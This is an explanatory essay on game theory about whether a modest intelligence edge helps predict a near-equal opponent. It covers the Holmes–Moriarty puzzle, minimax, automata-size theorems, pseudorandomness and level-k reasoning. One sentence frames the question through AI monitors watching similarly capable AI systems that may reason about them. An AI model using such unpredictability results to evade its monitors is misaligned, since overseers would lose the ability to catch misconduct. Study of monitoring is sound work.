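# Does extra intelligence help predict a near-equal strategic opponent?

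## What does it mean to out-predict an opponent?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the other will do. Examples include chess, poker, price wars, espionage and military deterrence. Each side has a reason to forecast the other, and common sense suggests that the more intelligent side will forecast better. It is far less obvious whether the more intelligent side still forecasts better, or how much better, when the two are close in ability.

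The economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known illustration of this difficulty in *Wirtschaftsprognose*, his 1928 book on economic forecasting. It comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story *The Final Problem* (1893). Sherlock Holmes is leaving London by the boat express, and as the train pulls out, his enemy, Professor Moriarty, appears on the platform. Holmes considers Moriarty "quite on the same intellectual plane as myself", so he predicts that Moriarty will do what he himself would do, which is hire a special train and give chase. Holmes therefore gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past.

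Morgenstern saw that the reasoning could continue past the point where Conan Doyle stopped it. If Moriarty can work out that Holmes will get out at Canterbury, Moriarty should get out there too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. But Moriarty may be able to work that out as well, and then Canterbury is the safe choice again. Either man can reverse any conclusion by thinking one step further, so the reasoning has no final step.

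### Forecasting something that forecasts back

A storm does not change course when someone forecasts it, but a strategic opponent can respond to being predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with a traveller who must choose among three bridges over a river. One is safe, one is exposed to falling rocks, and one has cobras on it. After watching the rocks and snakes for a while, she might estimate the risk of death at 10% on the rocky bridge and 20% on the one with cobras, and those estimates hold whatever she plans to do. If an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, however, the safe bridge becomes the obvious place for an ambush, and the pursuer can anticipate any reason she finds for preferring another bridge.

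The philosopher Michael Scriven tried to make a theorem of this. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person whose overriding wish is to prove a forecaster wrong. If she knows what data the forecaster has, and has the means to do the calculation in time, she can reproduce the forecast and then do something else. The data therefore support either a wrong forecast or none at all, however clever the forecaster. If she cannot reproduce the forecast, she can choose at random among her *n* options, which cuts the forecaster's chance of success to 1/*n*. (By Scriven's arithmetic, reproducing the forecast beats choosing at random by only 1/*n* of whatever a successful surprise is worth to her, so with many options the random choice does nearly as well.)

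Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that the argument tacitly assumes that both the forecaster and the avoider can finish their calculations. The amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts at which both have enough. If only the forecaster finishes, the forecast comes true, and if only the avoider finishes, the forecaster can do no better than a blind guess. Ability could therefore matter, because the result depends on who can out-calculate whom. But Lewis and Richardson do not say how large an advantage is required, and their reply concerns idealised reasoners with perfect knowledge and perfect reliability, which no real pair of rivals has.

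### The vocabulary, in matching pennies

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins Odd's penny if the two match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ.

Matching pennies is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A *best response* is the best choice given a particular forecast of what the other players will do. If Even thinks Odd is more likely to choose heads, her best response is heads. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as tossing the coin instead of placing it. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) points out that matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which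 both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. A *near-peer* is an opponent whose ability differs only modestly from yours and who also reasons about you. A classmate trying to guess how you will place your coin is a near-peer, but a coin-tossing machine is not, however well it does against you, because it doesn't reason about you.

The Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* describes equilibrium as a state in which every player acts optimally given correct beliefs about the others. In matching pennies, the correct belief is that the other coin will show heads half the time. This forecast is accurate, but it doesn't help a player guess which side the coin will show.

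With these tools John von Neumann and Morgenstern returned to Holmes in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding work of the field. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their treatment. They gave Moriarty the following payoffs, and since the game is zero-sum Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains:

| | Holmes stays on to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
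|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Suppose Holmes stays on to Dover with probability *q*. Moriarty then averages 100*q* by going to Dover and −50*q* + 100(1 − *q*) by stopping at Canterbury. Holmes wants these to be equal, because otherwise Moriarty would take the better one. They are equal when *q* = 0.4, and each is then worth 40 to Moriarty. By the same reasoning, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. The two men end up on the same platform with probability (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.48. Holmes reaches the Continent directly 16% of the time. In the remaining 36%, as in Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty speeds past.

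Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. Carter objected that this confuses the odds before the journey with its outcome, since Holmes will end the day either alive or dead. Holmes shows a similar confusion in the story when he tells Watson, as the special train goes by, that there are limits to Moriarty's intelligence. A Moriarty who played the equilibrium perfectly would go on to Dover six times in ten, so seeing him do it once is very weak evidence that he reasoned badly or that Holmes reasoned well.

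### Accuracy, payoff and being hard to predict

People may use "out-predicting an opponent" to mean any of three things. A player has a *predictive advantage* if she forecasts the opponent's choices more accurately than the opponent forecasts hers. She has a *payoff advantage* if she wins or earns more than the opponent, whether or not prediction is the cause. She may also just be hard to predict, which doesn't require her to forecast anyone's choices.

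In matching pennies, predictive advantage and payoff advantage coincide if both players act on their forecasts, because Even wins exactly when her forecast is right and Odd wins exactly when his is. Few games have this property. In the Holmes game at equilibrium, Moriarty's best single guess about Holmes is Canterbury, Holmes's best single guess about Moriarty is Dover, and each guess is right 60% of the time. Neither man has a predictive advantage, yet the game is worth 40 to Moriarty and −40 to Holmes, solely because of the payoffs attached to the outcomes.

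Being hard to predict is different from both. A player who tosses her coin breaks even on average against any opponent, strong or weak. If she instead shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this will win six rounds in ten and lose four, for an average profit of 0.2 pennies a round. Game theorists call this *exploitability*, meaning how much a perfectly informed opponent could win from a strategy beyond the value of the game, which is the average result each side can guarantee itself (here zero). So how much a player can gain by predicting an opponent depends on how far the opponent strays from equilibrium, and is zero if the opponent never does.

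Submarines occasionally make hard turns to check whether another boat is trailing them. Nachbar gives the example of a captain of the USS *Lapon* who reportedly used dice to randomise these turns. The dice made him harder to predict but gave him no information about who might be behind him.

### Where an advantage can come from

Even when a predictive advantage is real, its cause may be unclear. One possible cause is reasoning ability, which lets one side draw better conclusions from facts that both sides have. Holmes's success at Canterbury, taken at face value, is an example, because he thought one step further than Moriarty did. Economists model such steps as "level-*k* reasoning".

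Another is an *information advantage*, which means seeing something the opponent hides. In the same story, Holmes concludes that Moriarty turned up at the London station because his men had been watching Watson. Moriarty didn't need any insight into Holmes's mind to do this.

Experience with an opponent, or data about it, can also let a player out-predict it. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, mice played a version of matching pennies against a computer, licking left or right and receiving water when the two choices matched. The program used the complete history of choices and rewards for the session to predict the mouse's next choice, then made the opposite one. It did this by applying a rule to that record, which takes little general intelligence.

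Then there is skill at the game itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, separate a player's general ability from its skill at a particular game, and model the relation between them as a line with two flat ends. Below some minimum of general ability a player cannot play the game at all, and a little more ability changes nothing. Above the minimum, skill rises with ability. Past a certain point it goes flat again, because the player has nothing left to learn. They tried the idea on Counting-to-21, in which players take turns raising a count by one to four and whoever says "21" wins. Large language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs improved with the general ability of the model that wrote them until the models found the optimal strategy, after which the improvement stopped. (The fit was looser among the weaker models, and the measure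 of general ability was a public chat leaderboard, which is a rough one.)

Counting-to-21 is a useful example because its winning method involves no prediction. A player who says 16 can always say 21 on the next turn, whatever the opponent adds, and can get from 1 to 6, from 6 to 11 and from 11 to 16 in the same way. Someone who knows this will consistently beat someone who does not, and an observer may well mistake the method for foresight.

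This makes evidence about intelligence and prediction hard to interpret. In a fair test, both sides would have the same information, data and practice, and would differ only in how well they reason. Laboratory games can come fairly close to that, but contests between rival intelligence services can't, because each service puts much of its effort into making the information unequal.

### What an Elo rating measures

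To talk about modest advantages one needs a scale, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess and which AI researchers, Engels and colleagues among them, have borrowed. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess, and the expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings. Equal players expect 50% each. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player about 64%, a lead of 241 points about 80%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%, which is ten times the weaker player's score. An opponent 100 points weaker is a near-peer by any reasonable definition, but one 400 points weaker can hardly be called that.

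The 64% expected score measures the stronger player's payoff advantage and does not separately measure how well she predicts the weaker player's moves. Ratings are based entirely on results, and chess tournaments don't record what players expect their opponents to play. A player can score 64% by anticipating replies, but also by calculating more accurately, knowing more openings or blundering less often when tired. She may also foresee a strong move and have no answer to it.

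The size of the gap also depends on the game as much as on the players. In matching pennies, two players who both toss their coins have the same expected score, even if one is much more intelligent. In Counting-to-21, two players who have both found the winning method gain nothing from being cleverer. Being somewhat more intelligent therefore does not convert into a fixed number of Elo points, let alone a fixed rate of correct predictions.

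### When it pays to be predictable

Being predictable can never help a player in a zero-sum game, but it often helps in other games. Nachbar's example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. Meeting at A gives them payoffs of 8 and 10, meeting at B gives them 10 and 8, and missing each other gives both of them 0. Both do well if they can count on each other to go to the same place. In the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium, they miss each other about half the time and average roughly 4.4 each, less than the 8 that either would get from meeting at the place he or she likes less. Each player wants the other to predict him, and being more cunning gives neither an advantage.

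Being predictable can help deter an enemy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the Spanish commander Cortez burned his ships on landing in Mexico and made sure that the Aztecs saw him do it. They could then confidently predict that his soldiers would fight, since the soldiers had no way to retreat, and the Aztecs withdrew. Unpredictability can also deter, and Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives a chapter to threats that leave something to chance. But someone making such a threat still wants the opponent to understand the danger correctly, whereas Holmes wanted his opponent to guess wrong at Canterbury.

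The question is how much a modest advantage in intelligence helps a competitor predict a near-equal opponent, apart from any advantage in information, data or practice. It matters most in competition, where each side benefits from predicting the other and from being hard to predict. Theorists have studied players with limited powers of calculation. Experimenters have measured how many steps ahead people think, and whether those with higher test scores predict their opponents better. Poker programs provide evidence from games with hidden cards, while the records of intelligence services and conflict forecasters provide evidence from rivalries with real stakes and uncontrolled conditions. The question also has practical importance because developers now use AI systems to monitor other AI systems for misconduct, and the monitored system may be about as capable as the monitor and able to reason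 about it.

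## How much more capable must a player be before a rival's choices become predictable?

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which limits what any amount of intelligence can win in a two-player zero-sum game. Let *A* be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let *x* and *y* be mixed strategies for the first and second player. For any game with finitely many actions,

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\mathsf T} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\mathsf T} A y \;=\; v$$

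The left-hand expression is the most the first player can guarantee herself if she must announce her probabilities and the opponent then makes his best reply. The middle expression is what she gets if the opponent must announce first. The two are equal, so she loses nothing by announcing her probabilities, provided she keeps the outcome of each draw secret. Their common value *v* is called the value of the game. A player who mixes her actions in the right proportions averages at least *v* against any opponent, even one who knows those proportions.

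Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If a player chooses each action with probability 1/3, then whatever the opponent shows wins a third of the time, loses a third and draws a third. The average is zero for a genius and zero for a die. (She pays for this safety, because she also averages zero against a fool.)

Now suppose she plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who knows this can play paper every round, beating rock 40% of the time and losing to scissors 30% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of her strategy *x* as $v - \min_y x^{\mathsf T} A y$, which here is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. This is the most any opponent can average against her strategy, so once an opponent knows her percentages, extra intelligence doesn't increase the gain.

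Even that gain is hard to achieve. After 50 rounds, the sampling error in the observed frequency of rock is about seven percentage points, as large as the bias. A player who shows paper every round also has an exploitability of 1, so a near-peer who notices the pattern can play scissors once and recover what the player gained over ten rounds.

The theorem assumes that a player can make a fresh random choice every round. A player who can't must follow some rule, and a rival might work out that rule. Game theorists have determined fairly precisely how much more powerful the rival has to be, at least for machines.

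### Large machines against small ones

The standard model of a limited player is the *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state has an action, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's last move. In matching pennies, for example, a two-state machine could play heads in one state and tails in the other, switching states only after a loss. Anyone who knows the machine's rule and starting state can predict all its moves.

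In Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991), two players each choose a finite automaton, at random if they like, and the automata then play infinitely many rounds of a zero-sum game. The payoff is the long-run average per round. One player's automaton can have up to *n* states and the other's up to *m*, where *m* is larger.

His main theorem is that if (ln *m*)/*n* goes to zero as both machines grow, the value of the repeated game converges to the value of a single round, so the larger machine's advantage disappears in the limit. This holds when *m* is any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰⁰. With about exp(*c n* ln *n*) states, however, for some constant *c*, the larger machine holds the smaller one to its *pure-strategy maxmin*, which is the best a player can guarantee without randomising. In matching pennies that is −1, so the smaller machine eventually loses every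 round.

The larger machine wins by guessing and checking. It contains a counter-strategy for every possible *n*-state opponent and starts with the one for the first opponent on its list. Whenever the opponent makes a move that doesn't fit the current guess, the machine switches to the next one. The list is finite, so the machine can mispredict only a finite number of times.

The proof that a smaller advantage is worthless is more interesting. Neyman (1997), in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a short version, which for matching pennies goes like this:

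1. Before the match the weaker player tosses a fair coin *n* times. She builds a machine that plays the *n* results in order and then starts again from the first. It uses one state per toss and ignores the opponent completely.
2. Consider one run through the list. The larger machine enters it in one of its *m* states, and from then on its guesses depend only on the tosses it sees during that run. It therefore has at most *m* ways of guessing its way through the list, one for each state it might start in.
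3. The opponent chose the larger machine without knowing the tosses. So each way of guessing is right half the time on average, and the chance that it earns more than ε pennies a round over the whole list is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}$.
4. The chance that even one of the *m* ways does so well is at most *m* times that number. If ln *m* grows more slowly than *n*, the product shrinks to zero.
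5. The list never changes. If no starting state does well on it in one run, none does well in any later run either.

Suppose the weaker machine has 10,000 states, the stronger one has a billion, and ε is 0.1, which means winning 55% of rounds. The bound in step 3 is then e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Multiplying by a billion gives 2 × 10⁻¹³, so a machine 100,000 times larger than its rival has less than one chance in a trillion of winning at least 55% of rounds.

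This is because the larger machine can store what it learned about the list on earlier runs only in its current state. A billion states can record only about 30 bits, and the list contains 10,000 bits.

Neyman shows that when *n* is much larger than *m* log *m*, the player with *n* states no longer needs to draw her list at random, because there is a fixed list that no *m*-state machine can exploit, even if she publishes it. This protects her from exploitation but does not help her predict her opponent.

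### Ten states against how many?

Neyman narrowed the wide gap between "any polynomial" and exp(*c n* ln *n*) by proving that exp(*Kn*) states are enough, where *K* is any constant above the logarithm of the weaker player's number of actions. Makarov (2020) then worked out the simplest case, matching pennies (also called odds and evens), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*. To beat every *n*-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, a single machine needs about 2ⁿ states, up to a polynomial factor.

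The lower bound comes from counting loops. Suppose the small machine has ten states and cycles through ten coin faces forever. To win every round, the larger machine has to settle into a loop that produces the same pattern. There are 99 patterns of ten coin faces that aren't repeats of a shorter pattern, counting patterns that differ only in their starting point as one. Each needs its own loop of at least ten states, and the loops cannot share states, so the larger machine needs at least 990 states. Against a 20-state opponent, it needs at least 1,047,540.

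The upper bounds are much higher. There are about 10²⁴ different ten-state machines, and Ben-Porath's method of checking them one at a time takes about 10²⁵ states. Makarov noticed that a player who intends to win every round only needs to know how the opponent behaves while it is losing, and there are far fewer losing patterns than machines. His construction strings together many copies of each possible losing pattern in random order, and he shows that some ordering must work against every opponent. At *n* = 10 his formulas give a machine with just under a billion states, so the true minimum is between 990 and that number.

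*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) comes closest to showing what it takes to win 60% or 70% of rounds, a lower standard than winning nearly all of them. Neyman and Spencer call prediction effective when the larger machine does as well as if it saw the opponent's move in advance. In matching pennies against a machine with *k* states, the threshold for effective prediction is near 2ᵏ states. A machine with 2.001ᵏ states eventually wins practically every round, and one with 1.999ᵏ falls only slightly short, so there is no sudden jump at the threshold.

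What happens further below is an open problem, but an inequality that Neyman and Spencer use does limit it. Write the larger machine's size as $2^{\theta k}$. In the limit, the share of rounds *w* that it wins cannot exceed the solution of

$$1 - H(w) = \theta, \qquad H(w) = -w\log_2 w - (1-w)\log_2(1-w)$$

where *w* is at least one half and *H* is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability *w*. For θ = 0.5 the limit is 89%, and for θ = 0.1 it is 68%. If the formula is roughly right for a machine with 1,000 states, an opponent would need something like 4 × 10²⁴ states before it could hope to guess right two times in three.

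### Remembering more of the past

A player can also be limited by how many past rounds it can use to choose its next move, rather than by its number of states. Ehud Lehrer proved a very similar theorem for such players in 1988. In Neyman's account, a player who recalls *n* rounds loses nothing, in the limit, to a rival who recalls *m*, as long as log *m* grows more slowly than *n*.

A player with a short memory can play a very long random sequence, provided that no stretch of *n* moves occurs in it twice. She looks at her own last *n* moves, finds the one place in the sequence where they occur, and plays whatever comes next. With *n* = 100, a random sequence of a trillion coin tosses has less than one chance in a million of containing the same 100-toss stretch twice. A rival who recalls the last million rounds has practically no chance of earning even 0.01 pennies a round against this sequence.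 But the player's rule is a table with a trillion entries, so a "100-round memory" in this model is rather different from what people mean by a limited mind.

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, describe the two-player case as well understood and study three players, where a moderate advantage matters more. In one of their examples, each player shows a coin, and the third player loses a penny whenever all three match. On average, she loses a quarter of a penny a round if the other two choose independently at random, and would lose half a penny if they could secretly always match each other. They can approach that higher figure by basing their choices on shared history that she has forgotten. Bavly and Peretz prove that the amount of such coordination is at most proportional to *k*/*m*, where *k* is the pair's recall and *m* is hers. Once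 her memory outgrows every fixed multiple of theirs, they can no longer coordinate against her. That advantage is far smaller than an exponential one, but it only protects her from their coordination and doesn't let her predict their choices.

### Can two perfect reasoners learn to predict each other?

The results about machines concern unequal players. Other researchers have asked whether two players with unlimited reasoning power would learn to predict each other if they played long enough.

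No forecasting method works against every opponent. Nachbar gives a short proof in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996, published in *Econometrica* in 1997). Any rule that turns the history of play into a probability that the opponent will go left fails against an opponent who goes left whenever that probability is one half or less, and right whenever it is higher. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. This opponent is close to Scriven's contrary person, except that she doesn't have to want to refute anyone and may just happen to play this strategy.

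So a player can only hope to predict opponents of some restricted kind. Nachbar's theorem applies when both players try this. Each begins with a belief about the other's strategy, updates it by Bayes's rule, and plays a best response. Some strategies are classed as "conventional", which might mean all those below some limit on complexity. Ideally, each player would learn to predict any conventional opponent, and each player's own best response would also be conventional, since otherwise the opponent would have no reason to expect it.

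The two requirements are incompatible in matching pennies. Suppose the conventional strategies are to toss the coin every round, always play heads, or always play tails. A player who thinks her rival might use any of the three will want to watch for a while and then exploit any pattern she finds, but that strategy isn't one of the three. Adding it to the set doesn't help, because the best response to the enlarged set is more complicated again. Nachbar proves this for every neutral conventional set. Roughly, a neutral set treats both players and all actions alike, doesn't depend on the payoffs, includes trivial variants of its members, and contains some strategies that don't randomise. The result holds in matching pennies however patient the players are, and in most other games if they are impatient enough. Nachbar concludes that prediction can still succeed, but that caution and good reasoning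 alone cannot ensure it. The players would need to start with beliefs that already fit each other.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion without restricting what the players believe or how they learn. In their example, players A and B play matching pennies for snacks. B buys A an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

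Suppose A forecasts B's next move with enough confidence to play heads for certain. If B forecasts well, she foresees this and plays tails for certain. A's forecast was then bad, because a good one would have led A to play tails. Both players can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. A perfectly rational player randomises only if her two options are worth exactly the same to her. After ten rounds, B could have arrived at only finitely many forecasts, whereas her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.

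The full theorem covers players who plan ahead. It assumes a slightly perturbed zero-sum game in which players randomise over all their actions in every equilibrium. The perturbations are drawn at random once, and each player sees only her own. Both players optimise perfectly and learn only from observed actions. Under these assumptions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, by which Foster and Young mean that the average squared error of her forecasts never converges to zero.

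The theorem rules out two good forecasters, but one player could still forecast well while the other keeps getting it wrong. Since it assumes that both reason perfectly, it doesn't show whether a slightly better reasoner would be the one to succeed. The proof also depends on perfect optimisation. A player content with almost the best payoff could go on randomising despite a tiny preference for heads, and the argument would no longer apply.

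More recent work shows what it takes to overcome this difficulty. Kalai and Lehrer had shown in 1993 that players learn to predict their opponents if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of strategies rich enough to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to any computable game, using strategies that a program can approximate ever more closely, but with no general way to tell when the approximation is close enough.

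In known repeated games, these idealised players converge to approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, each learns to predict, correctly, that the other is about equally likely to show heads or tails, so neither can reliably guess the next coin.

### Is a larger machine a smarter one?

The exponential gap in the theorems about machines depends heavily on how one counts, so the evidence that a modest advantage in intelligence is useless against a careful opponent may be weaker than it seems.

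A memory of *b* bits can be in 2ᵇ configurations, so a machine with 2ⁿ states has only *n* bits of working memory. The smaller machine's list of tosses also contains *n* bits, but the list is part of its fixed design, and its number of states counts only its possible positions in the list. To beat it, the stronger player needs only enough memory to record the list on its first run, after which she can read off every later move. One kilobyte of memory holds about 8,000 tosses. Her advantage therefore comes more from data than from reasoning.

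A player with no limit on her machine does not necessarily need a very long match to outguess her opponent. Neyman and Spencer report that she can outguess a *k*-state opponent once the match lasts much longer than *k* log *k* rounds.

Ben-Porath says explicitly that his measure leaves out the difficulty of choosing a strategy. One can read his players as people of unlimited ability who must act through limited devices. His measure therefore excludes most of what "intelligence" suggests, such as spotting a pattern from a few examples or guessing an opponent's plans from her situation. The theorems are also asymptotic. The 10,000-state example above shows that the protection can be strong at finite sizes, but very small machines get little protection.

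The weaker player can avoid the notebook by never repeating herself. If she can toss a coin during the match, she needs only a machine with a single state that tosses every round, and no rival of any size gains anything. Neyman calls the theory of two-player zero-sum games between machines of this kind trivial. She therefore needs a supply of randomness rather than more states.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, showed that in a match of *n* rounds, a player with only (1 − γ)*n* random bits loses at least γ pennies a round on average to a rival with unlimited computing power. The rival lists every sequence the player could produce and, each round, bets with the majority of those that still fit. Every wrong bet eliminates at least half the list, which limits how often the rival can be wrong. With 70 coin tosses for 100 rounds, the player loses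 0.3 pennies a round on average, so the rival wins about 65 rounds. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the need for randomness to all two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria require mixing, showing that the number of random bits has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Making a little randomness last

Real rivals have limited computing power, which matters a great deal because the list of candidate sequences in Budinich and Fortnow's proof is exponentially long. No practical computer could work through it for a long match.

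Cryptographers rely on the same difficulty. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can tell apart from coin tosses. Equivalently, no efficient program that has seen the sequence so far can guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. A player can feed a seed into such a generator and play the output. If an efficient rival won noticeably more than half the rounds, the rival's program could be used to tell the output from real coin tosses, against which it would win only about half the time. This would contradict the assumption that no efficient program can tell them apart.

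Budinich and Fortnow show that for any δ above zero, *n*^δ random bits are enough once *n* is large enough. With δ = 1/2, a match of a million rounds would need about a thousand random bits. The rival's possible gain per round also shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*.

This supports Ben-Porath's conclusion about machines, but under more realistic assumptions. The sequence takes little computation to produce but a great deal to predict, so a weak player can remain unpredictable to a rival that has vastly more computing power and is cleverer in every ordinary sense.

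But the defence depends mainly on the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Hubáček and colleagues call their existence the major open problem of cryptography. They show that without such functions, an efficient rival can gradually reconstruct the hidden seed from the player's moves and win more than the value of the game, although how much more is unknown. The defence also assumes that the rival's computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the match, and that the seed is truly random and stays secret. A rival who steals the seed can predict every later move without superior reasoning.

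Extra computing power can also reduce the randomness a player needs to remain unpredictable. Budinich and Fortnow show that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, a player who can compute for longer than her rival needs only about log *n* random bits. She gains because her own choices are harder to predict, not because she predicts her rival's better.

None of this helps a player who doesn't know which probabilities to use, or who knows them but doesn't follow them. People are poor at producing random sequences even when they try. The right probabilities are obvious in matching pennies, but finding them in a game as large as poker takes an enormous amount of computation. A somewhat more capable player may get closer to them than her opponent does, and so win money without predicting anything specific to that opponent.

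## Does reasoning one step deeper than the opponent win?

Few people randomise in the proportions that equilibrium requires. Most people tend to guess what the other player will do, perhaps allow for the other player guessing too, and then stop. An opponent who reasons three steps ahead should be able to beat a player who stops after two, but only if the opponent can tell where she stopped.

### Guessing where the others stop

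In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to 70% of the average wins a prize. A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50, so she picks 35. If she thinks the others will all pick 35, she should pick 24.5, and if they will all pick 24.5, she should pick about 17.2. Each further step of reasoning multiplies the number by 0.7, so it approaches 0, the game's only equilibrium.

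*Level-k reasoning* is a model of players who reason only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player chooses without any strategy, usually at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and a level-*k* player to level *k* − 1. In the guessing game, a level-*k* player therefore picks 50 × 0.7ᵏ.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) collects 24 sets of results from games of this type. In one of them, 69 people played in groups of seven with the 70% target. Their average choice was 38.9, so the winning number was about 27. Someone who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have missed by 27, more than someone who picked 50 without any thought. A level-1 player would have missed by 8, a level-2 player by less than 3 and a level-3 player by 10.

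Game theorists make the same mistake. When 136 of them played with a target of two-thirds of the average, their most common choice was 0, but the average was 19.1, so the target was 12.7. Those who chose 0 had presumably solved the game correctly but overestimated how many of their colleagues would do the same.

A level-*k* choice is a best response to level *k* − 1, but it can be a bad response to any other level. If level-0 players of rock-paper-scissors favour rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock. A level-3 player therefore always beats a level-2 player but always loses to a level-1 player, who reasons two steps less. Similarly, if Holmes had reasoned one step further, he would have gone on to Dover and been killed.

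The guessing game is different with only two players, because 0 is then the best choice whatever the opponent does. If the two numbers are *a* and *b*, the target is 0.35(*a* + *b*), which is always below the midpoint between them, so the lower number wins. A player who sees this needs no forecast, just as the winner at Counting-to-21 needs none. (Camerer and colleagues report that people do choose 0 more often in pairs than in threes, though far less often than their model predicts.)

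### Allowing for a mixed crowd

It is rather implausible that everyone else has stopped at exactly the same level. In the *cognitive hierarchy*, which Camerer and colleagues proposed as an alternative, each player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^{k}}{k!}$$

where τ is the average number of steps. A player who takes *k* steps ignores the possibility that anyone takes as many as she does. She does know the relative numbers of the players below her, so she believes that the share taking *h* steps, for any *h* below *k*, is

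$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}$$

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 other games and got a median of 1.55, with half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggest using 1.5 for a new game. At that value, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more.

Take a large crowd of such players in the guessing game with the 70% target. Someone who takes two steps believes that 40% of the others take none and 60% take one. She expects an average of (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 35) = 41, and picks 28.7. Working through all the levels gives a true average of 35.0 and a winning number of 24.5. The table shows how far from it a player would land under each model:

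| Steps taken | Level-*k* choice | Misses by | Cognitive hierarchy choice | Misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 10.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 26.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 |

In the level-*k* model, a player's forecast gets worse after the second step because she has moved further from the crowd. In the cognitive hierarchy model, her forecast keeps improving, but the third step gains her less than 3 points and the fourth only 1. Camerer and colleagues show that, in general, the beliefs and expected payoffs of players who take *k* steps and *k* + 1 steps in this model converge as *k* grows, so the gain from an extra step approaches zero.

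This test also favors deeper reasoning, because the model assumes that the deeper player has an accurate picture of everyone below her. A real player has to learn this, and an average from other games is a poor guide because estimates of τ ranged from 0 to 4.9 across the 24 sets of guessing-game results. The estimates tended to be higher in groups with analytical training, and raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled them in one version of the game.

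In the model, two players who both take two steps of reasoning each assume that the other takes fewer, so both are wrong. Camerer and colleagues tried a version in which players allow for others at their own level. It fitted five data sets worse than the original did, which suggests that people tend to overlook opponents who reason as deeply as they do.

The effect of misjudging an opponent's level depends on the game. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno (2018), in *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games*, worked through the standard games with two players and two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player always does better by betraying the other, everyone above level 0 betrays. In the stag hunt, where both do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does badly, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice as level 1. Reasoning beyond level 1 therefore changes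 nothing in either game. In the snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the right choice can flip from one level to the next. It can also flip in games where one side wants to mismatch the other, such as matching pennies.

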